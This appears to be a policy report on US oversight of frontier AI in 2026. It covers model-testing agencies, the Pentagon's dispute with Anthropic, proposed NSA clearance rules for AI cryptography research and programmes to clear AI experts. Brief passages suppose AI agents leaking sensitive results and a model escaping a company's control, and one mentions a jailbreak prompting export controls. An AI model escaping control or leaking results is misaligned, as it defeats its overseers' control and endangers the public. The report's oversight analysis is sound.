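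According to Horizon, OpenAI and others in the industry wanted a civilian agency to evaluate the models and publicly urged the government to keep or expand CAISI's role. OpenAI has an interest in this because it has worked with CAISI since 2024 and may find its testers easier to deal with than an intelligence agency's. OpenAI's position is still reasonable, because a civilian agency can more easily hire people without high clearances and leave the secret parts of a test to others.

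Putting a civilian agency in charge would not guarantee openness. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president, as the head of the NSA does. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, raised the same reports in a letter to two White House officials (U.S. Senate, 2026).

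On 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" outside the government, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems and the automation of research that could make those dangers worse. This is much wider than the review in the order, which covers only cyber capabilities.

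Five Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Adam Schiff, pressed the administration on many of these points in a letter dated 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking and under what legal authority, how a company could submit technical evidence, how long a decision would take, and whether the company could appeal. They gave officials 30 days to reply in unclassified form, with a classified annex if necessary. Officials could divide the framework in the same way, publishing the rules and putting the benchmark's contents in a classified annex. The senators ultimately want Congress to write the review process into law.

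### Research centres and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists memo would keep the final decision with the NSA but give the testing to someone else. It suggests federally funded research and development centres, the kind of organisation RAND runs for the government. Four candidates already do classified work on cybersecurity or machine learning:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
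- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

The Pentagon would order a test from one of these centres, and the developer would give the centre access to its model. Staff there would run the classified benchmark on isolated computers and keep full logs. They would report for each standard whether the model exceeded the threshold, fell short of it, or had an inconclusive result. The NSA director would then decide. The memo compares this with FedRAMP, the programme for approving commercial cloud services, in which independent assessors run the tests and federal officials accept or reject the risk.

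The memo estimates the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, but leaves a firm figure to the Pentagon. It suggests a smaller pilot if the money is not available. The arrangement would also use some of the review's only 30 days.

The centres would be independent of the AI companies, because their sponsoring agencies fund them. They would be much less independent of the government, since the Pentagon sponsors all four and the NSA is part of it. JASON, the group of academic defence advisers, lost its Pentagon contract in 2019, so a centre's staff would have reason to worry about embarrassing their sponsor in a report. Even so, a second team could catch a faulty test before the NSA director relied on it.

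An AI safety researcher would mainly benefit by gaining a realistic employer that, like RAND, could sponsor her for a clearance long before a particular model arrived. She would have to leave her nonprofit or divide her time. The centres would have to recruit people with experience of frontier models, since past work on cybersecurity is not the same thing.

The memo also asks NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners after a period of public comment. NIST would base the criteria on what an organisation does, so a small water utility could check whether it qualified without contacts in Washington. CISA set up a similar industry partnership, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in 2021 without publishing clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and CISA's own advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join.

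In its memo, the Federation called for NIST to publish the criteria before anyone chose trusted partners, but the withheld messages suggest that officials had started choosing them in June. Published criteria would help independent evaluators only if safety testing counted as a qualifying function. Even then, trusted partner status would let them use a covered model early but not see why the NSA had designated it.

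### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Anthropic had supplied Claude for classified nuclear tests since 2024, but this record did not protect it in a contract dispute with the Pentagon. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept them. On 26 February Anthropic refused to drop its bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

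On 27 February, the day of Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside military work. He formally found Anthropic to be a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Hegseth relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight the designation in two courts.

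| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply-chain security law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the designation | April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
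| Latest known position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October; case open in November |

From April, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. MeriTalk explained that defence contractors could use Claude in their work for other customers.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. She found little evidence for the government's claims, writing that "the record is slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

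The appeals court majority accepted a different concern, holding that the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", ABC News reported. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

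At the appeals court hearing in May, the government's lawyer suggested that the main issue in its dispute with Anthropic was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Whether Anthropic's staff could keep secrets was never in dispute. Clearances do not address the government's worry, because vetting does not cover whether a company will accept the next contract. If the company loses the contract, its cleared employees lose their need to know, however trustworthy they are.

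### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic's second dispute began ten days after Trump signed the executive order. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter required Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

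The government cited an undisclosed national-security concern. According to the five senators, officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a way to get past some of a model's refusals. The action was the government's first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Commerce acted seven weeks before the voluntary framework and under separate powers.

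Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court. On 26 June the government let it restore access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Also on 26 June, after talks with the administration, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Neither company had a published standard to meet. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary review would presumably remember how quickly Commerce had acted against Anthropic.

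The directive also affected the people who knew the models best. A British researcher at Anthropic might have spent a year testing Fable 5 and then lost access to it on a Friday evening. By Anthropic's account, the letter made no exception for foreign employees whom the company or the government had already vetted. The senators later asked how the administration would avoid cutting off foreign staff who posed no risk.

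Anthropic regained much of its standing at the White House within weeks. By the end of July it had commented on the draft framework, alongside Google and OpenAI. But in September Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

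## The NSA's proposal to require clearances for AI work on cryptography

In December 2026 Reuters reported that the NSA was considering whether people at AI companies should need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. Under such a rule, a mathematician at a private company could need a clearance to make her own discoveries with the company's computers and money, rather than to read government secrets.

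### From private reports to proposed rules

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration and the leading AI companies had been discussing encryption privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

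According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had then asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Reuters' sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November.

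The public learned of the discoveries on 2 December, when the NSA confirmed in a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office that American companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The agencies did not say which cryptography was affected. Rumours spread, and bitcoin lost more than 20 per cent of its value, according to Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*.

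*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI tried to calm people down on 5 December with a statement they coordinated with the administration. The version published by Anthropic (2026) explains that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had promptly told the government. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models, including internal ones, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. The companies did not mention a pause.

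Reuters described the possible rules the next day in a story that Geo News republished as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The NSA was considering requiring clearances for sensitive work, limiting commercial users' ability to use AI to find weaknesses, and requiring companies to show it any significant findings first. It had already sent the proposals to the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

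### What officials and companies have confirmed

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| Companies told the government about weaknesses in some cryptography | The NSA, CISA, the White House cyber office, Anthropic and OpenAI, all on the record |
| Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their findings | Both companies, on the record |
| The NSA asked companies to pause | Unnamed sources in several news reports |
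| Work stopped at Anthropic in October and at Google in November | Reuters' unnamed sources, only one of them for the Anthropic date |
| The NSA is considering clearances, limits on users and a first look | Reuters' two unnamed sources |

The request to pause is probably real. Several news organisations reported it, though they may have shared sources. The two companies also argued in their statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which they would have had little reason to say if nobody had asked them to slow down. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies complied.

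The evidence for the clearance proposal is thinner because it comes from one story with two sources. The NSA did not respond to Reuters. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that on 8 December the NSA still did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. No agency had published a rule by then.

### How the government could impose it

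The NSA has no obvious power to require clearances for this work. Under Executive Order 13526, the main order on classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Mathematics that Anthropic's staff work out on their own does not clearly qualify. Cryptography also has no equivalent of the born-secret rule for nuclear weapons.

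The government could get around this by contracting for the research. Officials could then classify the results as government work, and the contract would give the researchers a sponsor. The small team the New York Times described could develop into something like this. The arrangement would be awkward for Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department.

The Commerce Department could also use export controls, as it did against Anthropic in June. Or the companies might agree to the NSA's terms, as they seem to have done with the pause, and then they would have no written rule to challenge in court.

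### Who would be affected

The proposal would hurt foreign staff most. Few could get clearances, so companies would have to seek exemptions or give the sensitive work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. A French cryptographer in that position would still remember her result, and she could take a job in Paris and continue the research there, where an American clearance rule would not stop her.

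American researchers would have to wait, unless the NSA accepted interim clearances for this work. If an agency sponsored a researcher on 7 December 2026 and her case took 243 days, the average for contractors, she would get her Top Secret clearance on 7 August 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of June.

Academic collaborators would also need a sponsor, and many universities do not allow classified research on campus. A professor who joined a cleared project might be unable to discuss it with her doctoral students or publish the results. The proposed limits on commercial users could also affect academics who have no connection with an AI company. Someone who designs a new encryption method has to try to break it, and a model's safeguards may be unable to distinguish her from an attacker. The safeguards that Anthropic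 and OpenAI announced cover only attacks on widely used cryptography, so they may restrict her less than the NSA's rules would.

Outside reviewers already cannot assess the undisclosed findings in public. By contrast, when Anthropic published separate research on post-quantum cryptography on 30 November, independent cryptographers judged within days that it posed no practical threat. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understands it, the experts who know about the undisclosed findings have promised secrecy and risk losing access if they speak. Requiring clearances would make that promise binding for life.

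The proposal is least suited to AI agents. Unreleased models helped find the weaknesses, and no clearance system vets models. An agent has no citizenship, debts or relatives to investigate, and the threat of prison does not deter it from leaking.

Suppose a cleared researcher sets a thousand copies of an unreleased model to work on a sensitive problem overnight. By morning, the copies may have produced a result that no cleared person has read, in logs that uncleared engineers can open. The government approves computer systems for classified work and could require companies to run such agents only on those systems. This would control where the results go but not show whether the model follows instructions.

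An agent might also reach a sensitive result by accident while helping an uncleared mathematician with an ordinary problem. A clearance rule could not catch this, because nobody would have known in advance that the work was sensitive, but safeguards inside the model could.

### The voluntary review of the 1980s

The NSA had tried to control civilian cryptography before. Until the mid-1970s, it had a near-monopoly on the field in the United States. Then academics began publishing powerful new methods, starting with Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's 1976 paper on public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key.

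In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that its conferences and journals might be breaking arms export law. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. Stanford's lawyers took the threat seriously, so Hellman, a professor there, presented two students' papers himself at a conference that October to spare the students the legal risk. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and lifted it after a public outcry.

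The Justice Department weakened the NSA's position the same year by concluding that requiring scientists to get a license under the export rules before publishing cryptographic ideas would violate the First Amendment. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's director, then sought an agreement with the universities. The American Council on Education, which represents them, convened a group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel.

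The agency wanted a law that would let it review papers before publication. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial instead. Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts, the agency would reply promptly with any objections, and a small committee with outside members could hear disputes. Authors and journals could refuse the agency's requests. Davida dissented, arguing that any such restraint was unnecessary and would damage research.

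Some researchers took part, and the NSA seldom asked for changes. The scheme gave the agency an early look at new work and gave authors some assurance against a surprise secrecy order. It also got the two sides talking after several years of threats. It is harder to say whether it protected any secrets, because only the NSA knew which papers worried it, and an author could publish alarming results anyway.

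The review faded as the field grew too large for it. Cryptographers founded an international association in 1982 and held regular conferences in Europe as well as America, so the NSA saw a shrinking share of new research. Banks and software companies wanted encryption for their products, and the agency put more effort into controlling exports of those products than into academic papers.

A case at Xerox in 1989 showed how little prior review could achieve by then. The NSA asked the company not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and Xerox agreed. But copies had already gone to reviewers, and the activist John Gilmore got one and posted it online.

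In 1993, the Clinton administration tried a different approach by proposing the Clipper Chip, which would have encrypted communications but let the government hold the keys. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious vulnerability in the system, and the administration eventually dropped it (Castro 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*). Under a rule like the one now proposed, Blaze might have needed clearance from the government whose design he was criticising.

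The 1981 review began after a researcher had written up a discovery, whereas the rules Reuters described would restrict who could look for one. They might also be easier to enforce, because the most capable models belong to a few companies and the NSA could easily contact them all. In 1981 the agency had to persuade hundreds of academics, who could refuse and could appeal to a committee.

### Time to upgrade, or time for rivals to catch up

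The first argument for the rules is the risk of theft. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' research and use it to break encryption, according to VandeHei, who notes that the companies are largely responsible for their own security. Replacing the cryptography in banks, hospitals and government systems takes years, and the longer an attack stays unknown, the more time they have to upgrade. The NSA also has the specialists to judge how serious a finding is.

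Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted much of this. He said on a podcast released on 6 December that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this research, which he called a "huge national security issue". But large companies and independent experts argued that research controls would damage national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

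Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, set out the scientific objection two days before Reuters reported the clearance proposal. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports caution in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, but opposes slowing the research itself. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Goldwasser also doubts that anyone can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she also has a commercial interest in the subject.

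A defender of the rules can reply that the NSA needs to keep a discovery secret only until the important systems have moved to something safer. That argument depends on how far behind foreign developers are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese developers kept working throughout, the pause could have used up almost two-thirds of that lead. Those estimates describe models in general, though, and the gap in cryptography could be larger or smaller.

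Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He also distrusts the NSA's double role as codebreaker and defender, saying "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

He has grounds for the suspicion. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA had secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys, and NIST later withdrew the algorithm. The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws it knows about, but Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. In its favour, the NSA warned the public on 2 December, sooner than the companies had expected, and told organisations to adopt stronger protection.

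A first look with a deadline would address some of these worries and fit Goldwasser's distinction. Companies could report a finding to both the NSA and NIST, which sets the civilian standards, and publish it after a fixed period unless the agencies gave good reasons for a longer delay. Security researchers already report flaws to software makers in much the same way. Without a deadline, the NSA could keep a finding secret for as long as it was useful for spying.

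The clearance requirement is harder to defend, because it addresses only part of the theft problem. Vetting might keep a spy off the cryptography team, but a thief who stole the model could repeat the team's research. The government would therefore also have to vet the engineers who can copy the model, many of whom have never worked on encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI said on 5 December that they had tightened security around their most capable models, which protects against such theft without removing foreign cryptographers from the work.

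## Attempts to clear AI experts quickly since 2025

If the NSA required clearances for work on cryptography, the companies' mathematicians would join a clearance backlog that officials have been trying to bypass since January 2025. In the fastest attempt, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave White House staff access to Top Secret intelligence the same day, but the memorandum was not meant for AI experts. Programs for technologists seem mostly to have sped up hiring without changing the vetting.

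The Army commissioned technology executives as part-time officers in a reserve unit called Detachment 201. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civilian workforce, launched Tech Force to bring in engineers for limited terms. Nonprofits offered fellowships in agencies. In June 2026, Trump ordered a reserve of outside AI experts, seven months after LawAI proposed something similar.

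| Route | Who qualifies | Time to access | Access given | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House interim clearances | Staff on a list kept by the White House Counsel | Immediate | Interim Top Secret and SCI, for up to six months | Dozens of staff covered, names undisclosed |
| Detachment 201 | Senior technology executives who are US citizens | About six months to join | Part-time advisory post; must qualify for at least Secret | Seven officers in a year |
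| Tech Force | Mainly early-career technologists | Months | Depends on the post | About 500 engineers by November 2026 |
| Rapid fellowships | Experienced technical and policy staff | Varies; a background check may come first | Depends on the host agency | Unclear |
| Strategic Reserve | AI experts outside government | Not specified | Not specified | No members announced |
| LawAI's reserve corps | Cleared experts from any sector | Days or weeks, if cleared beforehand | Short government appointments | Not tried |

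### Interim clearances for the White House

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump signed the *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the White House Counsel to give the security office a list of staff. Everyone on the list immediately received an interim Top Secret and SCI clearance for up to six months, and access to the buildings and computers their jobs required. The Counsel could add names later or revoke anyone's clearance. The memorandum set no limit on how many people could be cleared and no minimum check on them.

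Perez, Cohen and Lillis reported in *Trump grants temporary security clearances to officials* that a newcomer to classified work would usually need at least a review of their personal history form before receiving an interim clearance. Some of the incoming officials had never had access before, and others had not taken the polygraph required for the intelligence agencies' classified network.

Bradley Moss, a national-security lawyer, said in Salon's *Democrats want Trump to reveal who he's giving security clearances to* (2025) that Trump's personal assessment would be the only vetting. He thought the Constitution "arguably" allowed this but called it a serious risk. Representative Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, demanded the names of those given clearances and any records of their foreign contacts or conflicts of interest, according to Nextgov's *Senior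 Democrat wants to know who in the Trump White House got* (2025).

The White House defended the order by saying that new staff could not enter the buildings or use the computers they needed because the Biden administration had left a backlog. According to NOTUS's *Trump's Rush List for Security Clearances Poses Risks*, Republican senators said Trump had little choice, although some admitted that the order could be dangerous. The FBI did have hundreds of applications waiting. It had moved dozens of agents onto them, and some officials were pressing for checks to be finished in as little as 24 hours. But Trump's transition team had helped cause the delay by waiting about a month after the election to sign the agreements the FBI needed to start.

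The defence explains why the staff needed access quickly, but not why they had to skip the early checks. Experts told NOTUS that existing rules already let officials grant temporary clearances. Lindy Kyzer of ClearanceJobs, writing in Defense One's *Trump wants a faster security clearance process, too* (2025), thought the order had less to do with a backlog than with the president's power to clear the people he wanted when he wanted.

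In February the White House told the FBI to stop its full background investigations of dozens of senior staff and moved the checks to the Pentagon, according to Faulders and Martinez (2025), in *'Highly unusual': White House halts FBI background checks for senior staff*. Their sources said that agents had interviewed only a handful of aides before officials decided the process was too intrusive. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said he had full confidence in the Pentagon.

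It is unclear how many people on the list completed their vetting within six months, or whether any mishandled a secret. Members of the Senate intelligence committee told NOTUS that they had not seen the list. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, could not establish whether it covered staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, so it may have included technologists.

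A president could presumably do the same for a dozen AI evaluators once an agency had hired them. Six months would be more than enough for a 30-day review of a new model. However, a former official who had worked on clearances told Perez and colleagues that foreign intelligence services might withhold information from people who had not been vetted. American officials would have reason to hesitate too. Even if an order gave an evaluator access to a file, people who knew what the file left out might still decline to talk to her.

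### Executives in Army uniform

Detachment 201 began in June 2025, when the U.S. Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve. The Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* lists them as Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which supplies data software to the military; Andrew Bosworth of Meta; Kevin Weil of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer. Three more executives joined on 10 June 2026.

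Candidates need at least ten years' experience and a record of building up organisations, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026). They must also meet the general rules in the U.S. Army's *Direct Commission Program*, which exclude dual nationals and require officers to be able to obtain a Secret clearance, or Top Secret for some jobs. It is unclear what clearances the seven executives hold.

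The Army says it has cut the time needed to bring in tech executives as officers from more than 18 months to about six. The U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026) credits a simpler application process and does not mention faster vetting. After the commissioning ceremony, the three new officers still had to wait for projects while the Army reviewed their financial disclosures.

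Critics have mainly objected to conflicts of interest. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that the executives keep their civilian careers and that their companies hold billions of dollars in defence contracts. MeriTalk reported that the Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general in July 2025 to investigate the first four appointments.

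In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), an Army spokesperson said that officers must file confidential financial disclosures and withdraw from any matter that affects their finances. Lawyers review each task, and the law bars the officers from choosing suppliers. These rules seem strict enough to answer much of the criticism, but they also reduce what the Army gets from the officers. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar could not work on AI programmes in his reserve role and had helped manage talent instead.

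The officers also work part-time, and each owes the Army at least 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days. If all seven served only the minimum, they would contribute 784 hours a year, less than half of one full-time job.

The Army credits the first four with advice on munitions supply chains, autonomous systems and defences against drones. When DefenseScoop asked for more detail, a spokesperson repeated the same list. Miller was slightly more specific, saying that they had helped the Army place software developers in operational units and apply methods from self-driving cars to flying and seagoing robots. The Army is describing its own programme, so it is hard to know how much of this would have happened without them.

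Miller also explained why the executives were not hired as civilian advisers. He said units respond differently to someone in uniform who shares their training and can be sent to war. He may well be right about soldiers, but the uniform would probably matter less at the NSA, where an analyst would want to know whether the officer had been right about a model before.

Other versions of the scheme may be more useful to younger technologists. The Army has opened direct commissions to people with three to five years in technology jobs, who would join as lieutenants or captains. The Navy is recruiting engineers for a similar reserve unit and will consider their open-source projects, patents and published research. That would suit AI safety researchers, whose papers are not considered in clearance adjudications, but they would still have to be US citizens and willing to join the military.

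### Tech Force and the fellowships

OPM launched Tech Force in 2025 with a goal of hiring 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers. By comparison, LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge had hired about 250 people in a year. OPM wanted a first pilot group in place by spring 2026 and a regular cohort starting by September.

Tech Force started slowly. In May 2026, Nextgov's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026) reported that ten people had begun work. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, a former venture capitalist, blamed a "heavyweight process" of federal hiring rules. By 27 May the program had hired about 200 people, most of whom had yet to start, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program* (2026).

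Recruitment then sped up, and about 500 engineers had joined by mid-November, according to Robles's *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (2026). FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) notes that this was only half the goal. It was already twice as many people as the AI Talent Surge had brought in over a year. At the same rate, Tech Force would reach 1,000 around May 2027.

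These figures count jobs filled, and many government engineering jobs need no clearance. Tech Force's Pentagon branch may need more clearances. *Pentagon launches 'War Force' initiative to onboard tech talent* (Graham, 2026) reported the branch's launch in June. An early-career engineer could do useful work there on secret systems, but an agency trying to understand a dangerous new model would also want people who had spent years testing such models.

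Fellowships can recruit these more experienced people. In June 2026 Horizon announced an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to place technical and policy specialists in federal offices on an accelerated timetable, starting as soon as possible. Independent researchers usually lack an office that wants them and can sponsor a clearance if the work requires one, and the fellowship provides this.

The nonprofit TechCongress tried a similar approach in 2024. Its AI Security Fellowship offered a year at a federal agency, possibly the Energy Department or Homeland Security, to people with at least seven years of relevant experience. Fellows were to start in August or September, after passing a federal background check. They also had to declare any financial interest, their own or a partner's, that could affect their judgement.

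The fellows were to help carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. A fellow who started the previous August would have lost the main reason for her placement in less than six months. A fellow can also leave just as officials are beginning to rely on her, although she may keep those contacts.

### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has one sentence on the reserve that Trump ordered on 5 June 2026. OPM's director had 120 days to "initiate efforts" to set up the reserve of AI specialists from outside government, who would support federal work on AI and national security "as needed". OPM had to coordinate with the Homeland Security secretary and consult many others, including the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence.

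The memorandum does not mention clearances, pay, training, the number of members or any duty on employers to release them. Horizon described the reserve as a vetted pool, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised "top non-governmental experts", but the memorandum itself mentions neither vetting nor a standard of expertise. It also depends on Congress having provided the money.

The 120 days ended on 3 October. OPM does not appear to have announced any members, a budget or a way to apply since then. It could still have met the deadline, because the memorandum required it only to begin efforts, and a planning meeting might count.

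Eligibility for the reserve is also uncertain. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, says the reserve will draw on the private sector, but the memorandum's term, "non-governmental", seems broad enough to include universities and nonprofits such as METR.

Staff at some AI companies may be in a more awkward position. Under the same memorandum, agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One policy is that no company should be able to switch off or restrict AI that the armed forces depend on. The Pentagon objected to Anthropic on much the same grounds. The memorandum does not bar such a company's employees from the reserve, but after Collin Burns lost his post at CAISI, an Anthropic engineer might reasonably doubt that officials would call on her.

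### LawAI's reserve corps

LawAI's proposal of November 2025 is much more detailed. LawAI expects that the United States could face a national-security crisis involving AI within two to five years, such as the theft of a leading model or an AI agent spreading across networks. Officials would then need outside experts within days or weeks, but the existing hiring routes would take far longer. A Top Secret clearance with SCI access can alone take from six months to over a year.

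The corps would therefore clear its members before any crisis. They would keep their ordinary jobs, train together regularly and enter government for short periods as special government employees, with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. LawAI suggests the White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or NIST as possible homes. The Energy Department seems the strongest choice for nuclear questions, since its laboratories already have the cleared scientists and the computers. OPM, which Trump chose to set up the Strategic Reserve, has hiring expertise but would have to send recruits to other agencies.

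LawAI argues for a reserve partly on cost. It says that keeping hundreds of specialists on the government payroll at private-sector salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and that federal pay limits would probably prevent it anyway. A rough calculation with illustrative numbers supports this. Vetting 200 reservists at the 2023 price of $5,410 for a full investigation would cost about $1.1 million. Training them for ten days a year at $1,000 a day would add $2 million, and calling up 50 of them for 60 days would add another $3 million. Hiring the same 200 people permanently at $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year. The reserve would also need administrators and secure rooms, but it would still cost less than permanent hiring.

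Reservists' clearances could lapse between crises, when they may have no need for classified access. If the 24-month limit for contractors' employees applied, a reservist might have to wait for clearance again when a crisis came. The joint exercises could solve this if they used real classified material, which would give members a reason to be read in every year. Exercises based on invented secrets would be cheaper but might let their access expire.

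Nobody can know in advance which compartments a crisis will involve, so some members would still need to be read in on the day. A read-in takes hours for someone with a current clearance, if the compartment's owner agrees.

Employers are a harder problem. LawAI warns that they may refuse to lend people whose skills have suddenly become valuable to them too. If a model escaped from OpenAI's control, for example, OpenAI would want its best engineers working on its own response that week. Legal protection could stop the company from firing a reservist who answered the government's call, but it would do less to stop a manager from quietly advising her not to join in the first place. A small nonprofit might support the reserve in principle and still struggle to spare two people.

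Even if OpenAI released some of its engineers, conflict-of-interest rules could exclude them because they own OpenAI shares. A rival company's engineers might be excluded too, and using them would reveal OpenAI's secrets to the rival. People without company shares would be easier to use, which is a good reason to recruit from independent groups and universities. LawAI's rules would let them in if they were US citizens.

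LawAI also suggests contracts that keep outside experts on retainer for immediate use. An organisation such as Redwood could sign one without its staff becoming temporary officials, so the looser conflict-of-interest rules for contractors would apply. Redwood would still need a facility clearance for classified work, but the retainer might give an agency a reason to sponsor the clearance before it needed Redwood's help.

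LawAI's other proposals include more investigators, wider use of interim clearances, and consistent rules on past drug use. It also wants agencies to list the AI experts they already employ, along with their clearances. This would be inexpensive, and an agency might find that it already employs a cleared expert in the subject it needs.

### Intelligence officers at the laboratories

AI companies have meanwhile been hiring people with intelligence experience. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work between January and mid-November 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) takes these figures from Reuters, which compiled them from a company that tracks employment. The figures count people hired for counterintelligence work,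 so they may include some who never worked for an intelligence agency.

Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The companies have reason to spend the money, because in autumn 2026 the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room.

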